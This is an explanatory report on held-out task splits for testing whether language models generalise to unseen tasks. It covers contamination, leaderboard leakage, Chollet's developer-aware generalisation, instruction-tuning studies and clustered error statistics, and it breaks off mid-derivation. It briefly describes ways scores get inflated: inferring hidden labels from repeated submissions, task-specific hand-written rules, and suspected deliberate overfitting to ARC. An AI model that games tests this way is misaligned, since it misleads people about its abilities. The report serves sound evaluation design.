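# Held-out task splits: testing whether language models generalise to unseen tasks

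## What a held-out task split is

A held-out task split divides a benchmark by whole tasks. The organisers publish some tasks so that people can build systems for them, and withhold the rest until those systems are final. The withheld tasks then test whether a language model (a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written requests with text), or a system built around one, can handle kinds of work its makers did not prepare it for.

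*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent one or more tasks or abilities, and that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The paper traces the practice to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, which Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted for speech recognition and machine translation. Enrolled competitors used a public training set to develop prediction rules, which they submitted to a referee for scoring. Everyone knew the task in advance, which was fine for a speech recogniser because it was only expected to recognise speech. But people expect a general-purpose language model to handle requests that no benchmark designer listed, and a good score on announced tasks is only indirect evidence that it can.

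### Tasks, items and the other terms

In a hypothetical example, an organiser assembles a suite of ten tasks with 200 items each. The organiser publishes four of the tasks on a website: summarising dialogues, solving arithmetic word problems, answering multiple-choice questions about computer science, and judging whether a short claim is true. The other six, including putting the shuffled steps of a recipe in order and playing a small puzzle game, stay on the organiser's own machines.

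A *task* is a kind of problem with its own goal, format and scoring. An *item* is one instance within a task, such as a single dialogue to summarise. The four published tasks are the *development tasks*, which organisers also call open, public or demonstration tasks. The other six are the *hidden tasks*, also called closed, held-out or private tasks.

Other writers use these words differently. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, which this report calls an item. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for an individual question. The ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles, calls every puzzle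 a task, with some justification, since each has its own rule to discover. So a claim that a model did well on "200 unseen tasks" may mean 200 unfamiliar kinds of work or 200 new questions of one familiar kind, and readers need a description of the data to tell which.

A team that enters the invented competition will probably start from an existing model and *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand dialogues with good summaries. This adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Or the team may leave the weights alone and write a *harness*, which is the code, prompts, memory and tools through which the model runs on a task. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model call tools and act, from the evaluation harness, which gives the model the tests, records its steps and grades the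 results. In a competition, the team's harness is part of the system being tested, and it can contain as much task-specific preparation as the weights. For example, it might include a rule that detects dialogues and switches to a prompt tuned for summarising them, which wouldn't help with recipes.

While the teams work, a *leaderboard* ranks their entries by score. It is usually public and updated after every new entry. At a deadline, each team hands over a *frozen submission*, a model or system that nobody can change afterwards.

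### Hidden answers, hidden items, hidden tasks

"Hidden test set" can refer to three arrangements, which protect against different problems. The table shows what participants can see under each one before they submit their final work.

| What the organisers hide | Task and format | Test inputs | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | known | known | hidden |
| Items | known | hidden | hidden |
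| Whole tasks | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The usual contest in language research is the shared task, which *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) defines as a community-organised challenge where teams submit systems to solve specific tasks. Nothing about the task is secret. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, on detecting polarised writing in 22 languages. The organisers released pilot data so that participants could learn the data structure and the labels. The dataset had 73,681 training texts and 33,288 test texts. Each participant could make up to 999 submissions in the development phase, then up to five against a closed leaderboard, where only the last one counted. One of the strongest teams fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to produce its label as a single token, which worked well for this task but would be of little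 use for another. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), a position paper in favour of sealed exams for language models, points out that shared tasks are meant to measure how well people can adapt a system to a target they know.

Many shared tasks hide only the answers. *Overview of the 2024 ALTA Shared Task* (2024) describes a contest to spot AI-written sentences in articles that mix human and AI writing. The organisers released a new test set without labels, ranked each team on at most three submissions, and never published the labels. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021) describes the same arrangement, in which teams had a few days between the release of the unlabelled inputs and the deadline.

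Withholding the answers stops a team from training on the answer key. A cap on submissions also matters, because a team can infer answers from its scores. If a leaderboard reports exact accuracy on yes-or-no questions, a team can flip one answer, resubmit, and work out the correct label from the change in its score. A team allowed three submissions can learn far fewer labels this way than one allowed a thousand. But participants still have the inputs, so a team can study their style and topics, label some by hand, or copy a stronger model's answers. In the invented suite, a team with the 200 unlabelled dialogues might notice that most are phone calls about late deliveries and collect similar training examples.

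Hiding the test items prevents that kind of study. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a contest on detecting statements that language models make up, released training and development data in May 2026 but withheld the test sets. Participants filled in a notebook template (a document of runnable code), and the organisers ran the finished notebooks on the hidden data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched a similar testing programme in July 2026. It runs submitted models on data that their makers cannot access, so that the test data cannot end up in anyone's training set. Researchers call the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data *contamination*.

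The participants still know the task, though, since every task in NIST's programme has a specification document. NIST warns in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. It also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its expected performance across the larger population of questions *similar to* those in the set. Fresh items from a known task are good evidence of generalised accuracy, but they provide very little evidence of how a model would perform on a different task.

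Careful testers working within a single evaluation also often hold out only items, not whole tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to explore on two to five items, tune prompts and settings on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the data, and report results only from the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. In the invented suite, a team might tune on 150 items from each task and test on the other 50, so it would see all ten kinds of work while tuning. Under a held-out task split, the team would see every item from four tasks and none from the other six, which include the recipe task. It would therefore have no recipe examples to fine-tune on, no recipe format to write a prompt for, and no recipe scores for choosing between two base models.

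Even a hidden task may resemble a published one so closely that preparing for one prepares for both. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) also argue, in *Benchmark Contamination*, that a private test set prevents only the direct copying of items into training data, and that answers can still reach a model in other ways. The training data may contain the documents from which the items were written, as with a private genetics test built from published case reports. A question may ask for a prediction about something that has since happened. The items may be new but follow a template so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning. A system with web or file access may find the answers during the test itself. These possibilities seem plausible, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a private test set is not a complete defence. Real cases are harder to classify.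 When two outside coders applied the paper's scheme for classifying them to 29 documents, their median agreement score was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### From choosing the tasks to releasing them

To make a split, researchers choose the tasks and decide how to divide them, and these choices largely determine what they can conclude from the result. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, ran a contest on the puzzles of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which secondary-school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. They divided 14 sub-assignments into eight for development and six for the final test, and balanced the types of question across the two sets. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, the ARC Prize Foundation instead made the hidden games deliberately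 unlike the public ones.

In the invented suite, the organiser next publishes the four development tasks with their items, answers and scoring code, along with general rules on the input format, the time limit and the permitted base models. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case, a contest at a large machine-learning conference to fine-tune an open model within 24 hours on one graphics processor. The contest began on 25 July 2023 with its open tasks already public, and the organisers revealed the closed tasks only after submissions had ended in October.

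Teams then develop their systems, guided by whatever scores they can get. Saroufim and colleagues offered an automatic scorer in the competition's chat forum, which completed more than 700 evaluations on a subset of the open tasks. Some organisers prefer to base the interim leaderboard on tasks that nobody outside has read. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 120 tasks for this purpose and another 120 for the final ranking. The interim tasks are *semi-private*, meaning that they are unpublished but exposed enough that some leakage is possible. Some of this exposure comes from the scores themselves. If the organiser of the invented suite used two of the six hidden tasks for a running leaderboard, teams would keep the versions that scored well on those two, and after a hundred rounds the two would effectively be development tasks. The linguistics contest allowed ten submissions a day against its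 development puzzles, which gave teams a lot of feedback even though no participant ever saw the text. Testing commercial models adds a second kind of exposure. Most of them run only on their makers' servers and are reached through an API (a connection through which outsiders send requests), so testing one means sending it the text of the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* sets aside 55 semi-private games for testing such models and keeps another 55 private for the competition.

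Teams need to freeze their systems before the hidden tasks are released, because otherwise they can adapt to them. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes an in-between arrangement, in a contest on training language models with small amounts of text. The organisers chose some evaluation tasks to differ from the public ones, so that tuning to individual tasks would help less, and released the data two weeks before the deadline for models. The tasks were therefore hidden for most of the development period, but teams still had time for some fine-tuning.

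Freezing an entry gives more assurance when the organisers have the weights and code on their own machines, because that copy cannot change. When the model is behind an API, they have only a promise about the version, and Cruz and Aji point out that the organisers then cannot detect hidden routing or undisclosed tools on the company's side. They would report the two kinds of entry as having different levels of assurance, which seems right.

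Once the submissions are fixed, they are tested on the hidden tasks, preferably by the organisers. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark for learning new rules over a long period, the organisers rerun each learner's code themselves, because anyone who received the private tasks could copy them. The linguistics contest ran each entry on a single graphics processor for at most 30 minutes, without network access, so no system could look anything up or send the puzzles out.

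The last decision is whether to release the hidden tasks. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026), a contest on matching text to lists of job skills, released everything, including the test answers. Other researchers can now check the results and reuse the data, but those test sets can never be hidden again. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style work for AI agents, withholds the prompts, reference answers and run records of its 220 official tasks to prevent leakage and targeted optimisation. It publishes aggregate scores and three synthetic examples. This keeps the tasks usable for longer, but outsiders cannot reconstruct the task-level scoring and have to take much on trust.

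### What was hidden, and from whom

To interpret any result of this kind, we need to know what was held out and from whom. Answers, items or whole tasks can be held out. The people who fine-tune a model are often not the people who originally trained it, so what is hidden from one group may not be hidden from the other.

The organisers of the 2023 fine-tuning contest hid whole tasks from participants, who did not know which closed tasks would come up. But the organisers picked the tasks from popular research benchmarks, which the companies that trained the base models could have had in their training data. If so, participants could have started from a model already trained on those benchmarks without knowing it.

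The linguistics contest hid new puzzles of a familiar kind from almost everybody, whereas the 2023 contest hid its choice of tasks from participants but possibly hid nothing from the models. Two members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded the linguistics puzzles to a private store, and neither the participants nor the other organisers saw them. The puzzles were new, so no base model had trained on them unless somebody leaked them. Models could have trained on descriptions of the languages, however, and Sánchez and colleagues found that leading models might know something about some of them, though this did not help significantly. Everyone also knew what kind of problem to expect, since the olympiad has been setting such problems since 2003.

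## What counts as an unseen task

An organiser can truthfully call a task unseen if no team has read its questions, even if every team has spent months on very similar ones. So we need to know both whom the organisers hid the task from and how much it differs from tasks the model or its developer has already encountered.

### A ladder of novelty

The table lists five hidden tasks, roughly in order of how much they differ from the published dialogue-summary task in the invented suite.

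| What is new | Example of a hidden task | What a team can still prepare |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Summarising other dialogues | Everything except the dialogues |
| The task, within a known family | Listing the decisions that the speakers reach | Reading dialogues and condensing them |
| The answer format | Filling in a form with fixed fields for who promised what, and by when | Understanding dialogues, but not laying out the answer |
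| The domain | Summarising hospital notes | Writing summaries, but not the vocabulary or the medicine |
| The kind of interaction | Questioning the speakers, over many turns, to find out what they agreed | General skill with language, and little else |

The order is only approximate. A model that knows a lot of medicine may do better on hospital notes than on a task with an awkward format. Most real tasks are also new in several ways at once. The recipe task in the invented suite changes both the domain (cooking) and the format (an ordering instead of prose), so listing what changed is more informative than giving a task a single place in the order.

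In the least strict kind of unseen-task test, organisers hide only new cases of familiar tasks. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers 41 families of electrical engineering problems and can generate new cases in each family from a secret random seed. Three agents (systems in which a model acts through tools over many steps) each attempted one public case and one fresh case per family. All three scored at least as high on the fresh cases as on the public ones, so there is no sign of memorisation. However, the fresh cases may have been slightly easier, and the strongest agents scored so close to the maximum that a gap would have been hard to detect.

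Labels such as "out-of-domain" can make a test seem higher on the ladder than it is. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests guards, which are programs that judge whether an agent's action breaks a policy. Its in-domain test has 1,070 episodes from 187 scenarios, in groups that also appear in the training pool. Its out-of-domain test has 304 episodes from 67 scenarios, in groups absent from that pool. But both tests use the same families of policies, and the guard does the same job in each, so the out-of-domain test is on the second rung at most.

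For agents, the more demanding kinds of unseen task usually involve a new environment, meaning the website or software in which the agent acts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends splitting benchmarks by environment as well as by task, ideally with different websites, types of task and levels of difficulty in the held-out set. Otherwise an agent can score well because it has learned the layout of a particular website, such as where the search box is. The guide also distinguishes testing an agent in a new environment with no preparation from testing it after a few demonstrations there. The demonstrations reveal the format and part of the task, so the second test mostly measures how quickly the agent learns.

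### New to the model or new to its developer

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, distinguishes two kinds of generalisation that people often confuse. *System-centric generalisation* is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered. *Developer-aware generalisation* is its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered.

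The system-centric and developer-aware senses of "unseen" differ whenever a person does the preparing. Suppose a team in the invented contest gets an early look at the recipe task and adds a paragraph to its harness on how to order cooking steps. The task is still unseen in the system-centric sense because the model wasn't trained on it, but it is no longer unseen in the developer-aware sense because the team used what it learned from the task to write the paragraph. Chollet notes that the two senses become the same if we count the developer as part of the system.

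An old example is ANALOGY, a program Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the developers of such programs solve the test problems themselves and then write the solution as code. Intelligence tests for people assume that nobody has practised the questions, which is hard to ensure when the test-taker is a machine built to solve them.

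Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not make them unseen. Chollet points out that developers can prepare for every task in GLUE and SuperGLUE, two well-known collections of language tasks, because they know the tasks beforehand. New levels of a known video game don't count as unseen either, because they are new samples from a familiar distribution. He therefore asks that the evaluation set contain no task known in advance to either the system or its developers.

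Chollet also grades generalisation by its breadth. *Local* generalisation, the lowest grade, means handling new points from a known distribution. *Broad* generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the creators could not have foreseen. His example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. *Extreme* generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met.

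The developer-aware standard is much easier to apply to a hand-written program than to a large language model. We can ask a program's author what they looked at. A large model's developer is a company with many employees, and the training data includes a good part of the public web. Finding a task in that data shows that it was not new, but it is very hard to show that a task was new.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's official leaderboard reports only general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared, and all of them get the same short prompt and no harness. This rule is meant to exclude designers who know the public games or who prepare for that sort of game, for example by training a model on thousands of similar synthetic games. Although the foundation can refuse a harness, it can't inspect a company's training data, and it promises only to discount targeted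 preparation as far as possible.

Whether a task is new to the developer matters when somebody claims that the system will also handle tasks nobody prepared it for. An accountant who just needs invoices read correctly doesn't care whether the model worked out the method or an engineer wrote it in. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right measure when that task, as specified, is the system's whole purpose.

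### Where instruction-tuning research drew the line

Researchers needed a working definition of "unseen" when they began *instruction tuning*. Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on many tasks, each phrased as a request in ordinary language, in the hope that the model will then follow requests for other tasks. Three projects from 2021 and 2022 used slightly different definitions of "unseen".

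In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the training mixture contained no dataset from any cluster to which it belonged. Each cluster under test therefore needed its own model, trained on the others. This rule was stricter than the one used in some earlier work, which counted a dataset as unseen if that particular dataset was missing from the training mixture. Under the earlier rule, a model could train on one collection of entailment questions (does this sentence follow from that one?) and be tested on another as "unseen".

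The resulting model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model received worked examples. Adding task clusters to the training mixture generally raised the average score on three held-out clusters, although adding sentiment analysis made almost no difference. Instruction tuning worsened performance on held-out tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity.

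The figure of 20 out of 25 is based on the instruction wording that scored best on each dataset's development examples. So although the model was not trained on the task, the researchers used scores on it to choose the wording.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, were more careful about this. They also had 62 datasets, grouped into 12 tasks. They held out four tasks at once from a single model, T0: entailment, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation. They reported the median score over all the prompts for a dataset instead of picking a good prompt, and they chose the final version of the model using only the training tasks. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Their training also helped a model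 with only 3 billion parameters, contrary to the FLAN result for small models. They attributed this to different pretraining and more varied prompts, but tested neither explanation.

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They held out 12 types, which contained 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They also removed any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task. Holding out whole types doesn't prevent this overlap, because people can make quite different tasks from the same texts, such as answering questions about a passage and writing questions about it. The English track had 757 training tasks.

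Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model, scored 62.0 on the English test tasks, against 52.1 for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The scores are in ROUGE-L, which measures how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A comparison model trained on up to a thousand examples of each test task scored 74.3. The difference of about 12 points estimates how much Tk-Instruct would have gained from training on the test tasks. These tasks were unseen in a fairly weak sense, since the model received a definition of the task and two worked examples with every question.

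The non-English results need more caution. InstructGPT scored 52.8, only 2.5 points more than the 50.3 achieved by copying the answer from a random worked example. The multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1.

T0 scored only 32.3 on the English test, barely above the 30.2 of the untuned model it was built from. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions differed too much in style from those in T0's training data. If so, T0 could generalise to four unfamiliar types of task but not to an unfamiliar format. Webson and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving T0 the same questions from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, with and without instructions. Removing the instructions raised the median accuracy from 33.65 to 57.93 per cent. A change of format should count as its own level of novelty, and a split that holds out types of task but keeps one style of prompt doesn't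 test it.

Later models soon trained on tasks that had been held out. T0's makers released two further versions. T0+ added GPT-3's evaluation datasets to the training mixture, and T0++ also added most of SuperGLUE, which left only entailment and a set of novel tasks from the community benchmark BIG-bench as held-out tests. Coreference was therefore unseen for T0 but not for T0++. *OPT-IML* (2022) dealt with this problem by reporting separate results for wholly held-out categories, new tasks from categories in the training mixture, and tasks on which the model had trained directly. Nobody outside OpenAI could say which of these levels applied to InstructGPT, because the company had not released the training data.

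Holding a task out of the fine-tuning data also doesn't remove it from the base model's pretraining data. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, so pretraining on them directly trains a model to answer questions from memory. They checked the pretraining data for leaks of their held-out tasks, and cite an estimate that 57 per cent of the test examples in one dataset, LAMBADA, had appeared in GPT-3's training data. All three projects also drew their splits from tasks their developers already knew, so they are good studies of system-centric generalisation but did not measure developer-aware generalisation.

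### Which claim needs which holdout

How novel a benchmark's held-out tasks need to be depends on what people want to conclude from the results. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI Agents That Matter* that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the published one. They then checked 17 agent benchmarks against this principle.

| What the benchmark is supposed to show | What it has to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
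|---|---|---|
| Skill at one task under fixed conditions | New items of the same sort | 1 of 1 |
| Skill at one task as conditions change | Items of a different sort, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Ability to do any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Ability to work in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout. Seven had none and gave no sign that their developers planned one. The other five held out something too similar to the published material to test the claim being made. For example, ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, has a hidden set with unfamiliar rooms but the same six types of task as the training set.

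Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be because its makers hadn't said, so some of these classifications could reasonably have been different. But they counted a holdout as suitable even when the makers had only announced that they planned to create it, so the low total isn't due to overly strict criteria.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of six websites and had no held-out set. The leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8 per cent, more than double the best baseline from WebArena's makers, partly by using hand-written rules for particular tasks. For example, it reached a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This rule would fail if the site changed its addresses, and it would be useless on another site. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that STeP's developers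 aimed to solve a fixed set of known tasks, but a reader would be wrong to take the score as evidence about web tasks in general. They expected STeP to do drastically worse on new websites, which seems almost certain for the hand-written rules, but they didn't test this.

A more recent count, in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), looks at agents instead of benchmarks. Of the 13 agent harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 11 had been run on only one of its nine benchmarks, and one generalist harness had been run on eight. For most of these harnesses, then, there was no evidence of generality to assess. The figures don't show whether benchmarks have better holdouts than in 2024.

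### Two hard cases

In late 2025 the ARC Prize team tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC puzzles are grids of coloured squares, but a language model receives them as grids of whole numbers. The team's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still used the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6 in a line of its reasoning quoted in *ARC Prize 2025*: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

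The model is unlikely to have guessed ARC's colour scheme by luck, since other schemes number colours differently. The standard codes for computer terminals, for instance, use 3 for yellow and 6 for cyan. The model had almost certainly learned ARC's scheme and recognised the puzzles from their layout alone.

Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, and the colours are no evidence that the model had met any of those rules. On the ladder, the puzzles were new tasks in a family that the model knew well. This is real novelty, but less than people usually have in mind when they call ARC a test of unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize team suspects something stronger than familiarity. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model invent ARC-type puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, until it had covered the space of possible puzzles so densely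 that a hidden one would contain little that was new to the model. The colour evidence is compatible with this, but we would also expect it if the model had merely read the public puzzles and the many discussions of them online. The team says that it can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

The other hard case is a hidden task that resembles a public dataset commonly used for training. Suppose the organiser of the invented suite writes 200 new pairs of sentences and asks whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first. Nobody has seen the pairs, and no team knew that the task was coming. But public collections of entailment questions have circulated for years, and most general-purpose models have probably trained on some of them. The task counts as unseen under the older rule, which excluded only the same dataset, but not under FLAN's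 rule. FLAN's rule is better here because keeping the items secret doesn't make the type of task new to the model.

It is harder to decide whether a task counts as unseen when the model has trained on a similar one. Detecting paraphrases is similar to judging entailment, since two sentences that mean the same thing entail each other. Wei and colleagues considered the tasks so similar that they removed all paraphrase data from training before testing entailment. Webson and colleagues kept it in. They argued that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both, and one of them checked two entailment datasets and found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cited an earlier experiment in which training on paraphrases beforehand made a model worse at entailment.

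A task can still count as unseen if training on related tasks helps. Instruction tuning is meant to produce that help, and FLAN improved on held-out clusters because of it, so a definition that ruled it out would exclude every success. It matters whether the help comes from one closely related task or from many distantly related ones. Researchers can find out by retraining the model without the closely related task, but outsiders can't do this with a commercial model.

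The names of task families can also be misleading. ReCoRD is officially a question-answering dataset, but nearly all its questions test coreference, meaning the model must identify what a phrase refers to. Webson and colleagues kept ReCoRD out of T0's training, but they admit that they could not inspect every question-answering dataset for similar cases.

### Measuring novelty by the length of programs

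ARC-AGI-3 uses a practical test of whether two of its puzzle games are really different. The test compares a single program that solves both games with two separate programs, one for each game, put end to end. If the single program can be at least 50 per cent shorter, the games are probably too similar.

For example, if the separate solutions are 300 and 340 lines long, or 640 in total, a joint solution of 320 lines or fewer would count against treating the games as separate tasks. The idea is that solutions to similar games share code, which a joint program needs to include only once.

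The threshold is more lenient than it sounds and is best understood as a filter for near-duplicates. Suppose each separate program is the shortest possible solution to its game. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the longer of the two separate programs. It can therefore reach half their combined length only if they are equally long and one program of that length solves both games. If one game takes 200 lines to solve and all its mechanics reappear in a game that takes 600, half the total is 400 lines, but the joint program needs at least 600. The pair passes, although the smaller game adds nothing new. Real programs are rarely the shortest possible, so in practice the test will exclude somewhat more pairs than this, depending on who writes the programs and in what language.

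It also compares games only with each other. Two games can be quite different and both be familiar to a model, which is why the designers separately required every game to be unlike existing video games. Chollet's 2019 paper has a formula for the missing comparison, between a task and the system that attempts it. Write *H*(*Sol*) for the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard, and *H*(*Sol* | *IS*) for the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when it can draw on everything in the system before training on the task begins. The system's *priors* for the task are then

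$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS)}{H(Sol)}$$

Chollet's *P* is the share of a task's solution that the system already has at the start. If the shortest description of the solution takes 1,000 bits from nothing but only 200 with the system's help, *P* is 0.8, and the task is mostly familiar. A *P* of 0 means that nothing in the system helps. This measure treats novelty as a matter of degree, which fits the hard cases better than a yes or no. No general procedure can compute these shortest lengths, and Chollet regards a full measurement of prior knowledge as impractical. He recommends instead that designers list the knowledge their benchmark assumes, and that people compare only systems that start with similar knowledge.

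## What a score on hidden tasks can show

Suppose a system averages 70 per cent on the six hidden tasks of the invented suite, and the organiser announces that it generalises to unseen tasks. The score does not establish this by itself. The organiser also needs four premises:

1. Nobody fitted the system to the hidden tasks.
2. The scoring reflects ability at the tasks, and not the answer format or the time limit.
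3. There are enough hidden tasks.
4. The hidden tasks represent the tasks that the claim is about.

If all four premises are true, the system will probably average about 70 per cent on other unseen tasks of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out inferences this way in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, using a method from the theory of psychological testing. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one weak step can undermine the conclusion however strong the others are. When a premise is only partly true, they recommend narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it.

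### Whether anyone fitted the system to the tasks

A base model may have trained on a hidden task years before the contest, or a team may have kept the best of many variants on an interim leaderboard that drew on the hidden tasks. The best reply to this concern is that some dependence between a system and its test often does little harm. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for years before Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by the original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the classifiers did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs but kept the same ranking. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate classifiers, which is hard to explain if tuning to the old photographs caused it. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new photographs.

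This is reassuring about reusing one test set, which leaks little except scores, but much less so about training on a hidden task, which raised scores by about 12 points in the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments. But fitting to hidden tasks nearly always raises the score on them, so a low score is good evidence against the claim that a model generalises to unseen tasks, even when we suspect a leak.

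### Whether the scoring reflects ability

A system can lose marks on a task it is able to do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1 per cent required structured answers, such as JSON, which can be difficult for models to produce. Complicated instructions can also hurt weaker models more than strong ones, so they can change rankings as well as lower scores. In an extreme case, T0 scored 24 points higher on HellaSwag without instructions. Time limits cause a similar problem, because a system that runs out of time gets the same zero as one that cannot do the task.

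An organiser can rightly treat following instructions and producing the requested format as part of handling an unfamiliar task if the claim is about finished systems, since someone who wants a form filled in has no use for a good essay. This doesn't hold for claims about whether a model can summarise or reason. For those, Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries.

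How models rank can also depend on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. The low estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Still, if an organiser runs each model with only one harness, the result supports a claim about the model with that harness, but often not about the model alone.

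Scoring can be too generous as well. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a classifier could therefore earn full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer by guessing "miniature schnauzer" along with tiger, pirate, shovel and fan.

### Why the task is the unit of sampling

Six hidden tasks with 200 items each give 1,200 scored answers, but six tasks are a small sample for a claim about how the system will do on other tasks. The 200 recipe items, for example, all share a format, a domain and a scoring rule. If the system misreads the format, it will fail nearly all of them, and we learn little more from 200 failures with the same cause than from 20.

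The same problem arises within a single task when its items come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an imaginary, much larger population of questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller computed the *standard error* of a model's score, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. It was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for shared passages, so the 9,622 questions gave a score about as precise as 1,000 independent questions would have given.

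The larger figure is a *clustered standard error*. To compute it, we add up how far the scores in each group *c* lie above or below the overall average, and call the total $D_c$. With *N* questions in all,

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}}{N}$$

When scores on questions about the same passage tend to be all above average or all below it, their deviations add up to a large total and the standard error grows. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the deviations largely cancel and the standard error stays close to the ordinary one. In a held-out task split, the questions are grouped by hidden task instead of by passage.

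Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, which ignores templates, contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

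Grouping doesn't always matter this much. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix problems in 12 Python repositories, and the repository accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variance in a typical agent's results. Concentrating 40 problems in two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Tasks with different goals and formats probably differ more from one another than these repositories do, but this depends on the suite and the systems being compared.

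### How many tasks are enough

We can split a system's score on item *i* of task *j* into three parts:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + t_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the system's average over all tasks of the relevant kind, $t_j$ is how much better or worse it does on task *j*, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left over for the particular item, including luck. If an organiser draws *k* tasks independently and *n* items from each, the variance of the mean score is

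$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{kn}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between items within a task. Extra items shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

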